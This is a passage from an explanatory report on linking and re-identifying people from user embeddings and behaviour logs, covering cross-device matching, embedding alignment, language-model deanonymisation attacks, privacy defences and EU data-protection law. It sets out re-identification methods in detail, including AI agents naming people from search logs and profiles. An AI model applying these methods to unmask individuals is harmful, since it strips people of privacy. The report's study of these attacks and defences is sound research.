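100,000 × (1/100)³ = 0.1

Real visits cluster at busy hours, so the attacker would need more posts than this. Shi and colleagues intend the method mainly for tracing criminals who use cryptocurrencies, and also describe a version in which the investigator tempts the target into posting more often. The method needs the exact time of each visit, which logs record but an embedding that summarises months of activity is unlikely to preserve.

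If two companies already know some of their shared customers, they can learn a mapping between their embeddings. The simplest kind is a matrix **W** that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖**Wu**ᵢ − **v**ᵢ‖²

Here **u**ᵢ is the shop's vector for shared customer i, and **v**ᵢ is the streaming service's vector for the same person. If both vectors have 256 numbers, **W** has 65,536 entries and each shared customer supplies 256 equations, so 256 customers would in principle be enough to determine it. But what people buy only loosely predicts what they watch, so the companies would need many more, and the mapping would probably lead to people similar to Ana more often than to Ana herself.

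Companies can find shared customers by comparing hashed email addresses, as described earlier. The mapping learned from those customers also applies to people who gave an email address to only one company or to neither.

Recommender researchers have linked user data across domains to improve recommendations rather than to identify people. In *Latent User Linking for Collaborative Cross-Domain Recommendation*, Ahangama and Poo (2019) trained one network for each of two domains and joined the networks where each produces its user vectors. Their Amazon data covered 35,025 people whose activity in both domains was known. Using the first domain improved recommendations in the second, so tastes carry over to some extent. But the researchers gave the model the matching records and didn't test whether it could find the matches itself.

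Shared products might take the place of shared customers in aligning two services' embeddings. Partalas (2025), of Expedia, discusses aligning the hotel embeddings of different travel brands, whose inventories usually overlap in part. A hotel that two brands both sell could serve as a fixed point, even if neither brand knew which customers they had in common.

### Aligning two spaces without known pairs

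Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed how to align two text encoders without a single known pair. (Rishi Jha, the first author, is not the Jha who studied Topics.) Their method, vec2vec, starts with two collections of vectors that different encoders computed from different texts. It trains a translator between the two spaces under several conditions:

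- A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back must end up close to where it started.
- Vectors must keep their similarities to each other after translation.

When the researchers dropped either of the last two conditions, the translator they tested stopped finding the right texts.

The vec2vec test ran the same 8,192 texts through both encoders, translated one set of vectors, and checked whether each translated vector was closest to the other encoder's vector for the same text. Across 20 pairings of encoders, it was closest 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, which were very different from the training texts, the range was 1% to 100%. The method also needs a lot of vectors. For one pairing, 50,000 from the unknown encoder gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave 1%. *mini-vec2vec*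 (2025) proposes a simpler version that uses linear transformations.

Some encoders needed no translation. When two of them were built on the same type of base model, comparing their vectors directly found the right text at least 99% of the time. Companies that adapt the same public model could therefore accidentally produce comparable vectors. This seems less likely for behaviour logs, because each company tends to train on its own vocabulary of events.

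Even perfect translation would remove only the second of the two obstacles in Ana's case. In the vec2vec test, both encoders were given the same text, but the shop and the streaming service record different behaviour. A translated shop vector would still describe her shopping, and the attacker would still have to guess which viewing habits go with it. Jha and colleagues also expect their method to work for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, and two behaviour encoders may differ in both.

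Researchers have tried unsupervised alignment on user embeddings, but those embeddings came from social networks. *Unsupervised Adversarial Graph Alignment with Graph Embedding* (2019) reports that, on real-world networks, its method performed about as well as methods that learn from known pairs, and sometimes better. *Cross-Network Social User Embedding with Hybrid Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds noise to two social networks, computes an embedding for each user, and then learns a transformation that aligns the two sets. *Unsupervised User Identity Linkage via Factoid Embedding* (Xie, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes a related method that uses the facts attached to each account to place accounts from both networks in one space from the start.

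In a social network, these methods can use the connections between people, which a shop's log doesn't have. If Ana and her friends all use the same two networks, the pattern of connections around her will be similar in each. No published test seems to have aligned user embeddings from two separately trained behaviour-log encoders without known pairs.

### Matching devices for advertising

Advertising companies have worked for years on an easier version of the problem, linking one person's phone and laptop. A single tracker records activity on both devices, so the events have the same format and often include the same websites.

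The best-known public test is the 2016 CIKM Cup, a competition held with a conference on information and knowledge management. Data Centric Alliance supplied browsing logs from 339,405 devices, with an average of 197 events each. It hashed every word in the web addresses and page titles, so contestants could compare pages but not read them. Contestants also received 506,136 pairs of devices known to belong to the same person.

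Phan, Tay and Pham (2016) described their winning method in *Cross Device Matching for Online Advertising with Neural Feature Ensembles*. They treated each device's page visits like the words of a document, computed vectors of 300 numbers from them, and shortlisted each device's nearest neighbours as candidate matches. They then trained a classifier on the known pairs and applied it to every candidate pair, using the distances between the vectors and the differences in hourly and weekly activity.

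Their precision P, the share of submitted pairs that were right, was 0.40. Their recall R, the share of true pairs they found, was 0.44. The competition combined the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.42

About 48,000 of the 120,000 submitted pairs counted as correct. But the organisers scored the entries against only half of the true pairs, so some of the pairs marked wrong may have been correct.

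In the winners' own tests, a plain nearest-neighbour search using only the distance between vectors scored only about 0.07 (the likely reading of a table that mixes fractions and percentages). The vectors contained useful information about identity, but the classifier needed known pairs to learn how to use it. An attacker with leaked embeddings and no known pairs might do much worse than the winning score suggests.

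Tanielian, Tousch and Vasile (2018), researchers at the advertising company Criteo, trained vectors specifically for matching in *Siamese Cookie Embedding Networks for Cross-Device User Matching*. They used a Siamese network, which runs two browsing histories through the same encoder and learns from known pairs to score how likely they are to match. Combined with hand-made features, it reached an F1 of 0.468, compared with 0.459 for a method Phan published in 2017. The researchers scored the two methods differently, so this small gain may not mean much. The network could also handle devices it hadn't seen in training, which was a more practical advantage.

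Later work treats each log as a graph, with web pages as points and the user's moves between them as lines. Taghibakhshi, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network with Cross-Attention for Cross-Device User Matching*, tested several such models on the same logs but split the data differently, so only results from the same source are directly comparable:

| Method | Reported by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
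| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 winner | Phan and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Phan's 2017 method | Tanielian and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Siamese network with other features | Tanielian and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Siamese network | Taghibakhshi and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Earlier graph model | Taghibakhshi and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| New graph model, one vector per device | Taghibakhshi and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
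| New graph model, page-by-page comparison | Taghibakhshi and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to user embeddings. The first of these methods condenses each device's log into one vector before comparing, while the second starts by comparing the pages of the two logs with each other. The improvement from 0.45 to 0.51 suggests that a single vector loses some, but not most, of the detail that helps match devices.

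IP addresses also help, because people often use several devices on the same home network. *GraphTrack* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) linked devices through the IP addresses they used and the websites they visited, in data from 154,000 people with two to five devices each. The method can use known pairs but doesn't require them, and it also connects devices that visit different websites with similar audiences. It still reached an accuracy of 0.72 when the researchers assigned a tenth of each device's history to the wrong devices.

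Companies in this industry link a person's devices deliberately, so that they can apply what they learn on one device to the others. Recommendations and advertisements are worse when a person's history is split between a phone and a laptop. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a bank could use device matching as an extra security check at login. None of these uses requires a name. Cross-device tracking has still raised public concern, and the US Federal Trade Commission held a workshop on it in 2015 and published a staff report in 2017.

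Less is known about current practice. Wang and colleagues mention companies that reportedly use graph analysis but haven't disclosed how. The Teads model described earlier isn't trained to connect devices. No company seems to have published a recent accuracy figure for its own device matching.

### From a link to a name

Someone who has linked several pseudonymous records needs a name for only one of them. A login is the most direct source of that name. If Ana browses a shop on her laptop without logging in, and the shop links that session to her phone, where she is logged in, it can attach the laptop history to her named account without using outside data.

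A public profile does the same for an outsider, as when Ana reviews products under her own name. So does a purchased list that pairs names with details that also appear in the linked records, such as an email address, a device identifier or a few purchases. Shi and colleagues note that many tracking companies sell the data they collect to data markets and advertisers.

Each step can introduce errors. If the link between laptop and phone has a 40% chance of being right, the name has at most a 40% chance of being right for the laptop, however reliable the login is. Errors can also spread. Phan and colleagues assumed that if device A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The assumption raised their F1 score only from 0.4155 to 0.4204, and they considered it risky enough to limit each group to five devices. If one device in a group has a name attached, a single wrong link can give that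 name to several devices that belong to someone else.

### What language models can do with text and with logs

The strongest recent evidence on matching people across services comes from text. Lermen and colleagues searched for the people behind 987 named LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They could check the matches because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

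A language model first summarised what each person had revealed about themselves. A text encoder turned the summaries into vectors, and a second language model picked one of the 100 nearest candidates or none. A third model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. At a threshold where 99% of the accepted matches were right, the attack found 45.1% of the people. The vector search alone found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix attack that compared 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

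The attack's success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the attack found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 27% among 100 million.

Every target in this test had a Hacker News account, which is not true of most people on LinkedIn. At the 99% threshold, the attack made a wrong guess for about 0.5% of targets. If this rate stayed the same but only one person in 100 had an account, a search for 10,000 people would give about 45 right matches and 45 wrong ones. People who link their profiles openly are also probably easier to find than people trying to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge.

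In a separate test, an AI agent with web access tried to name people from their Hacker News profiles. It named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

The result was very different when the profiles contained only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users and tried to match their posts in the largest film community with their posts in five smaller ones. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of the users. A user's two sets of posts had only 2.5 films in common on average. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Ana's shop and her streaming service have no items in common.

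A third test, the closest to a behaviour log without text, split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart. The language-model attack linked a third of the users across the two periods at 99% precision. A simpler attack that used only the communities each person had posted in linked almost none, even at 90% precision.

This suggests that the text contained most of the identifying detail, but it doesn't show that behaviour logs are safe. The simpler attack ignored when and how often people posted, and a more careful method identified most shoppers in the grocery study described earlier.

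Language models can also match records in logs that have no written posts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent two film ratings with dates, altered at random, and asked it to find the matching record among 1,000 Netflix users. The agent succeeded 79.2% of the time with GPT-5 and 53.3% with Claude 4.5, compared with 56% to 60% for the original Netflix attack. But the two ratings came from the Netflix record, so this tested matching within one service.

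Ko and colleagues also tried to put names to search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They excluded histories in which people had plainly identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names. From the rest, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers picked histories that looked promising, so this result is not a success rate for ordinary users. But it shows that a behaviour log can lead to a name without a prepared list of candidates, at least when the log contains words the user typed.

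These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. But every test started from readable records, and an agent that has only Ana's embedding has no text to search for. Someone who also had the encoder or example histories might be able to translate the embedding into descriptions such as "new parent" and "gardener", as the Amazon researchers did, but those descriptions fit far too many people to identify her.

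## Whether changing the embedding prevents linking

A company can try to make embeddings harder to link by changing the vectors, their pseudonyms, or how it trains the encoder. Linking fails only if Ana's April vector is no closer to her March vector than other people's vectors are. Few researchers have tested whether defences meet that standard. Most published defences for user embeddings aim to hide gender or age instead.

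### Noise on the vector

The simplest defence is to add a random number to every coordinate. For example, suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, have vectors that are 0.6 apart. The company adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each coordinate of Ana's vector and releases the result. An attacker who already has both original vectors guesses that the noisy one belongs to the customer whose original is closer to it.

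The attacker goes wrong only if the noise pushes Ana's vector more than halfway towards Ben's, a distance of 0.3, or one standard deviation:

P(wrong choice) = Φ(−0.3 / 0.3) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. In a vector of 256 numbers, the noise has a total length of about 0.3 × √256 = 4.8, while the original vector may have a length of only 1. Most of the noise doesn't hinder the attacker, because it points in directions that don't separate Ana from Ben.

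If the company releases Ana's vector four times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the four. Averaging halves the noise, and the chance of a wrong choice falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The last column of this table extends the example to a search among 1,000 strangers, each 0.6 from Ana:

| Releases averaged | Noise left per coordinate | Chance that one stranger looks closer | Strangers who look closer, out of 1,000 |
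| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 16% | 159 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.003% | 0.03 |

Noise therefore protects Ana better in a large crowd, but the protection weakens as releases accumulate, as probably happened in the location attack described earlier. A company could instead draw the noise once and always release the same noisy vector. Averaging would then not help the attacker, but anyone who saw the vector twice could link the two copies exactly.

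A fair test of a defence should let the attacker pool several vectors. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) does this for brain recordings. The attacker builds a template of each person from one session, then combines several recordings from a later session, for example by averaging their vectors or taking a majority vote. Pooling made the attacker more accurate when there was no defence, so the study measures session linking separately from recognition of single recordings. An attacker would have many vectors to pool if a shop recomputed its embeddings every night.

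Differential privacy prescribes how much noise is enough for a formal guarantee. The standard Gaussian mechanism uses:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here σ is the noise per coordinate, Δ is the largest possible distance between two people's vectors, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so Δ = 2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 19 times the length of the vector.

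At that level, the attacker would pick Ana over Ben 50.6% of the time, barely better than random guessing. Using its own data, the company could tell two customers' vectors apart only 52% of the time, even if the customers had exactly opposite tastes. Repeated releases would require still more noise.

Newer methods try to choose better where to add the noise. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) concentrates it on the dimensions of a text embedding that carry whatever the user wants to hide. On six datasets, this leaked less and kept the vectors more useful than two other differential privacy methods. The tests covered attacks that recover text, not attacks that link people. Choosing the dimensions would probably be harder when the goal is to prevent linking, because the habits that identify Ana may be spread over most of the vector.

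Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Data Betray Users*, add Laplace noise to a learned representation and then regenerate the data from it. Their attacker infers who knows whom from public Yelp reviews. Without the defence, it recovers about half of the true social ties and wrongly flags 10% of the pairs who have no tie. They estimate that using these ties to send 500 fraudulent messages would earn a return of 109%. With their main noise settings, small campaigns like this would lose money. The paper does not test whether the defence prevents an attacker from linking two records of the same person, which is a different task from inferring social ties.

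Users can also change the input themselves. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) studies re-identification from embeddings of chatbot conversations. Its defence appends a message so that the model embeds the conversation as if it were about another, randomly chosen topic. The attacker can still compare conversations in other ways, such as by counting four-character sequences, an attack the study also includes. One extra message may not change those counts much.

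### New pseudonyms every week

Changing pseudonyms leaves the data intact and removes only the label that links one period to the next. Energy companies change the pseudonyms on smart-meter readings, typically every week or two. A household's monthly consumption is easy to find out, for instance from a bill, and can single out its detailed record. If each pseudonym lasts less than a month, no record covers a full month of readings to match against that figure.

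In *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, Creţu, Rusu and de Montjoye tested whether an attacker could link each household's weeks of data back together. They used hourly electricity readings from 5,139 households, supplied by the energy company EDF UK. They trained encoders on the first 40 weeks with the triplet loss described earlier. Each encoder condensed a household's 168 readings for a week into a vector of 32 numbers. The attack then matched each household's vector from week 42 to the closest vector from week 41.

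| Method | Households searched | Right household first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing the raw readings | 5,139 | 5.2% |
| Best earlier attack | 5,139 | 14.7% |
| Encoder, same households as in training | 5,139 | 54.5% |
| Encoder, households new to it | 5,139 | 52.2% |
| Encoder, mostly new households | 67,309 | 29.2% |
| Encoder with gas readings as well | 5,139 | 73.4% |

The encoder found ten times as many households as a direct comparison of the readings, so the embedding made households easier to recognise. The attacker also doesn't need past data on the target. An encoder trained on other households did nearly as well, so a public dataset or an old leak might be enough to train one.

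To rejoin a whole month, the attacker has to link three pairs of consecutive weeks. If each link has a 54.5% chance of being right, the chance for the month is:

0.545³ ≈ 16%

The best earlier attack would have reached 0.3%. The researchers compare these figures with a 5% risk threshold that a United Nations data-sharing platform uses, and point out that the older attack would have made weekly pseudonyms look safe. Once the attacker has linked a household's weekly records for the month, they can search for its monthly total, a step that earlier research found to be almost 100% accurate.

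The 16% is a rough estimate that treats the three links as independent. A household with regular habits is probably easy to link every time, so the true share could be well above 16%. But the same arithmetic with the 29.2% from the larger dataset gives only 2.5%, which is below the threshold. The researchers also accept that an attacker might not always be able to piece together a full month.

An attacker can also separate good links from bad ones by the gap between the best and second-best candidates. With electricity and gas readings, one setting accepted 63.3% of the right matches and 5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about 46% of households would be linked correctly and about 1% wrongly. The paper gives 39.8% for the correct links, which doesn't follow from its own rates. These were closed-world tests, so they don't show how many false links would come from households that had moved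 away.

Changing pseudonyms less often makes the attack much easier. For the longer periods, the researchers averaged each household's weekly vectors, and the results resemble the noise example. Week-to-week differences in a household's behaviour average out, leaving its routine.

| Each pseudonym lasts | Relinked, electricity | Relinked, electricity and gas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 55.5% | 75.8% |
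| 2 weeks | 73.6% | 84.8% |
| 4 weeks | 84.2% | 90.2% |

Changing pseudonyms daily would presumably protect people better. The researchers didn't test this and think companies are unlikely to do it, because it would make the data useless for most purposes. Even weekly changes prevent studies that follow the same households over time.

User embeddings have a further problem that meter readings don't, because a company usually computes them from a long window of activity. If the window covers 90 days, as in one of the Alipay systems, and the pseudonym changes every week, then Ana's new vector shares 83 of its 90 days with her old one. The two vectors would be almost identical whatever her habits. To avoid this, the company would have to discard her history whenever it changed her pseudonym, and the embedding would lose much of its purpose.

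### Coarser data, shorter vectors and groups

In the smart-meter study, rounding the readings to two significant digits barely affected the attack, which still relinked 53.8% of households. Rounding to one digit reduced this to 30.0%, though an attacker who also had gas readings could relink 66.9%. At one digit, 84% of the electricity readings became 0, 0.1 or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which is too coarse to show whether a household had cut its consumption by a few percent. The encoders were trained on unrounded readings, so an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better.

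Shortening the vector looks no more promising by itself, because 32 numbers were enough to relink half of the households. A company would have to reduce the vector's detail much further, until many people share the same output.

FLoC, the abandoned Google proposal described earlier, gave websites only the number of a person's group, or cohort. Each week, the browser turned the list of websites a person had visited into a short string of bits, using a method called SimHash that tends to give similar lists the same string. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), a central server then merged any cohort that was too small with others.

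In Google's own trial of the algorithm, every cohort had at least 2,000 members. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, applied the algorithm to a year of browsing from more than 90,000 American devices. More than half of the sequences of cohorts were unique after three weeks and more than 95% after four, which confirmed the critics' warning about these sequences.

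Berke and Calacci also checked whether cohorts revealed race or income. People in different demographic groups browsed differently, but FLoC was no more likely than chance to sort them by either. A system can therefore keep such attributes fairly well hidden and still give almost everyone a unique label.

Replacing each customer's embedding with the average for, say, ten similar customers would have the same weakness. A single release would hide Ana among ten people, although the company would then have to treat all ten alike. If the company regrouped its customers every month, an attacker who followed the averages over time could narrow down which member was Ana. Fixed groups would avoid this, but they would become less accurate as people's tastes changed.

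### Differentially private training

Many companies that mention differential privacy apply it while training a model. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, the change to the model that would fit this example better. DP-SGD then adds two steps:

1. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. A gradient **g** becomes **g** / max(1, ‖**g**‖/C), so one of length 5 shrinks to length 1 if C is 1.
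2. It averages the gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise before updating the model.

No single example can then change the finished model much, and someone who inspects the model can't tell with any confidence whether Ana's data was in the training set. But this guarantee covers only the encoder's parameters, θ. The company computes Ana's embedding, f(θ, Ana's log), after training, from her real log and without any noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how close f(θ, Ana's March log) is to f(θ, Ana's April log).

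Leaving Ana out of the training data altogether is the extreme case. The encoder then contains no information about her, which is stronger protection than a guarantee with any finite epsilon. It can still recognise her, however, as the smart-meter encoder recognised about half of the households that were not in its training data. Noise during training could make an encoder worse at telling people apart in general, which would help Ana, but this side effect is not guaranteed.

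Some recommenders have no encoder and learn each user's vector directly as part of the model, so private training can protect the vectors themselves. But the guarantee often covers only one rating at a time. The film data used in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) had about 138 ratings per person. If epsilon is 1 for a single rating, it can be as high as 138 for an average user's whole history, which is too high to give useful protection.

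Parsarad and Wagner measured how private training affects recommenders' accuracy and training time. At an epsilon of about 1, a neural recommender lost less than 10% of its accuracy. Two simpler models lost more, especially for people with niche tastes, and a variational autoencoder lost the most. Private training made each pass through the training data take the neural recommender about 1.5 times as long on the film ratings and 46 times as long on Yelp reviews.

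They also tested adding noise to the log itself. This protection does carry over to Ana's embedding, since it covers anything computed from the protected log. The method keeps each item that a user liked with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and adds each other item with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 1, those probabilities are 73% and 27%. In a shop with 10,000 products, this would drop about a quarter of Ana's purchases and add some 2,700 that she never made. The epsilon again applies to a single item, so the guarantee for her whole log would be far weaker.

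### Hiding gender and age

Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, treat re-identification and the inference of private attributes as separate problems and try to solve only the second. They train an attacker model to predict each user's age, gender or occupation from the user's vector and list of items. They train the recommender against it, to make good recommendations while keeping the attacker's predictions poor. The two models adapt to each other until, ideally, the recommender has removed the information that revealed the attributes.

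The drawback is that the recommender learns to fool one particular attacker. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, avoid this by using noise instead. Their system, GERAI, adds noise to the personal details that users supply and to the loss function during training. They tested it on film ratings from 943 people. The attacker saw the films that each person had rated, along with five recommendations, and the table gives the attacker's F1 score, where lower is better for the user:

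| | No protection | GERAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring gender | 0.851 | 0.760 |
| Inferring age group | 0.697 | 0.677 |
| Inferring occupation | 0.277 | 0.260 |
| Recommendation hit rate, top five | 0.365 | 0.333 |

The recommendations became about 9% less accurate, while protection improved moderately for gender and little for the other attributes. The formal guarantee is also weak for personal details, where it matters most. Zhang and colleagues set epsilon to 20 for these, which allows the probability of an output to differ between two people by a factor of up to 485 million. At 0.5, the system could no longer capture what people liked. Because the attacker sees the rated films unaltered, GERAI would not stop a matching attack like the one on the Netflix data.

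Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, work on the user embeddings directly. The vectors of all the women in a dataset form one cloud and those of the men another, and a classifier can infer gender wherever the clouds differ. RAID computes a cloud in between and trains the recommender to move both onto it, until:

P(vector | woman) = P(vector | man)

No classifier can then do better than guessing, whatever its design. On one set of film ratings, the attacker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on women and on men) fell from between 70% and 75% to 50%, the level of a coin toss, with all three recommenders tested. Feng and colleagues ran other defences on the same four datasets:

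| Defence | Average fall in the attacker's balanced accuracy | Average fall in recommendation quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise on the finished vectors | 19% | 59% |
| Removing the attribute after training | 22% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

RAID was less effective on the largest dataset, which covers music listening by 130,046 people. The attacker still inferred gender from one recommender's vectors with 64% balanced accuracy, down from 73%. Adversarial training sometimes helped the attacker, raising balanced accuracy from 72% to 98% with another recommender on the same data.

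RAID seems to be the best of these defences for hiding gender or age, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against linking, which Feng and colleagues didn't test. It makes women's vectors as a group resemble men's, but Ana's vector can still have its own place among them and return there every month. RAID also keeps the vectors from clustering too tightly, because they would otherwise lose other useful differences between users. An attacker needs those differences to link Ana's sessions.

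Gender and age also do little to identify someone. Two genders and three age groups make six combinations, so even an attacker who knew Ana's combination would have about 167,000 candidates out of a million. Singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits of information, and these two attributes supply at most 2.6. If the embedding hid both perfectly, the attacker could still use all her other habits.

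### Removing identity itself

Adversarial training can also be aimed at hiding identity, by replacing the model that predicts gender with one that predicts who the person is. *Privacy-Aware Human Mobility Prediction via Adversarial Networks* (2022) does this for location histories. An encoder turns each history into a vector, and three other networks use the vector to reconstruct the history, predict the person's next location and identify the person. Training rewards the encoder when the location prediction succeeds and when the other two networks fail. The designers choose the weight of each goal.

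A later version, *Privacy-Aware Adversarial Network in Human Mobility Prediction* (2022), tested the method on four datasets and reports that the best setting improved privacy by 45% and usefulness by 32%. Of these defences, this is the closest to what Ana needs. But a relative improvement in privacy doesn't show how many people an attacker could still recognise, and a defence may fail against networks other than the one it was trained against. In the earlier home-sensor study, researchers removed enough information from the vectors to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy almost to chance, but a small neural network still identified half of the people.

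Removing identity from an embedding also conflicts more sharply with keeping it useful than removing gender does. A shop can usually recommend garden tools to Ana without knowing that she is a woman, but it needs to know that she gardens, and her lasting interests help make her recognisable. According to the smart-meter study, removing a household's identity from its data should in theory stop profiling attacks, but is hard to do while keeping the data useful. The conflict may be milder for short-term uses, such as predicting what Ana will click in the next ten minutes, which depend less on who she is. Nobody seems to have published a test of identity removal on embeddings of clicks or purchases against a newly trained attacker who can pool several vectors and search for the same people months later.

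## Whether a user embedding is personal data

Ana's embedding is almost certainly personal data under European law for the shop that computes it. Whether it is also personal data for a company that receives it depends on what that company knows and what it does with the embedding, and lawyers disagree about the details. This matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data.

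### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives the most detailed official interpretation of that definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

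The board first asks whether information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. An embedding relates to Ana through its content, because it summarises what she did. This is true even though nobody can read the numbers, since information can relate to someone even if it takes some processing to reveal the link.

The board then asks whether the person is identified or identifiable. In its reading, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name, so the legal concept is wider than re-identification. A shop that links Ana's sessions and shows her different offers has legally identified her, even if it never learns who she is.

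Recital 26 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, counts only "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, so a theoretical possibility isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice disregards means that have an insignificant chance of success in practice because identification would be impossible, take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or break the law. The board warns companies not to count on an attacker's lack of motivation, and expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

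A low average success rate is not enough to satisfy this test. The board wants the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, and an attack that correctly links 1% of 10 million people links 100,000 of them. But a correct inference counts only if the attacker has some reason to trust it. In one of the board's examples, a company correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which employee it got right, so the inference doesn't count. The confidence scores that Tournier and de Montjoye built for their location and grocery attacks could therefore matter in law, because an attacker can use them to pick out the matches that are probably right.

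### Singling out, linkability and inference

European regulators adopted three criteria for anonymity in 2014: singling out, linkability and inference. The draft keeps them under the names No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. Suppose the shop has a table with one row per customer, and each row contains a pseudonym and a vector of 256 numbers.

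The table fails the singling-out test, because hardly any two customers will have the same 256 numbers. But a unique row is not automatically personal data. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary by digidata, frames the harder question as whether a row's uniqueness lets someone distinguish Ana and treat her differently. If nobody can connect Ana's row to a person, an account or a visit, its uniqueness has no consequences for her.

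Linkability depends more on the evidence. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* says a dataset meets this criterion if nobody can link a record, "with certainty or high likelihood", to the same person's record in another dataset. The EDPB considers a dataset likely to meet it when the information hasn't been recorded elsewhere and doesn't correlate with similar information from other contexts. Shopping routines are nearly the opposite, as the phone and grocery experiments showed. Adding noise may not be enough either. Citing the Netflix attack, the EDPB warns that it is hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent linkage.

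For inference, the board asks whether someone can learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data. Suppose someone uses the released version to infer that Ana is a new parent. If the same process run without Ana's data would produce a version equally good for that inference, the inference comes from knowledge about the population and doesn't count.

Under this distinction, what an encoder reveals about new parents in general probably passes the test, because leaving one customer out of millions barely changes the encoder. But a table of embeddings made from D′ has no row for Ana, so anything someone infers from her row depends on her data. If they can also identify her, the table fails the test.

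### Whose means count

The shop can identify Ana easily, while a company that receives only her vector may not be able to. The Court of Justice has dealt with this difference in several cases, which Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, compares:

- In *Breyer*, German federal websites had stored visitors' IP addresses. Only the internet provider knew who was behind an address, but after an attack the website operators could go through the authorities to find out. The Court counted that legal route as a means available to the operators.
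- In *Scania*, a vehicle manufacturer had to give independent repairers vehicle identification numbers. If the repairers can reasonably link a number to its owner, it is personal data for them and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it.
- In *IAB Europe*, the data was a string of characters recording a person's consent choices for online advertising. Many people can have the same string, but companies could combine it with an IP address. The Court treated that as enough to identify a user.

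Stalla-Bourdillon reads the last case as a shift. The Court no longer asked whether anyone could connect the IP address to a name or home address, apparently because the advertisers wanted to profile people and didn't need either to do so.

The leading judgment is now *EDPS v SRB*, of 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without telling the commenters beforehand. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions and found in their favour. A lower court then annulled that decision.

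On appeal, the EDPS (2025) argued that the primary perspective should be that of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The SRB had kept the identifying information and was working towards the same purpose as Deloitte, so the EDPS called separating their perspectives "wholly artificial".

The Court agreed only in part. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), it held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data in every case and for every person. Good pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people about recipients arises when the controller collects the data, so only the controller's perspective matters. The SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without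 declaring the comments anonymous to Deloitte.

### One vector, three holders

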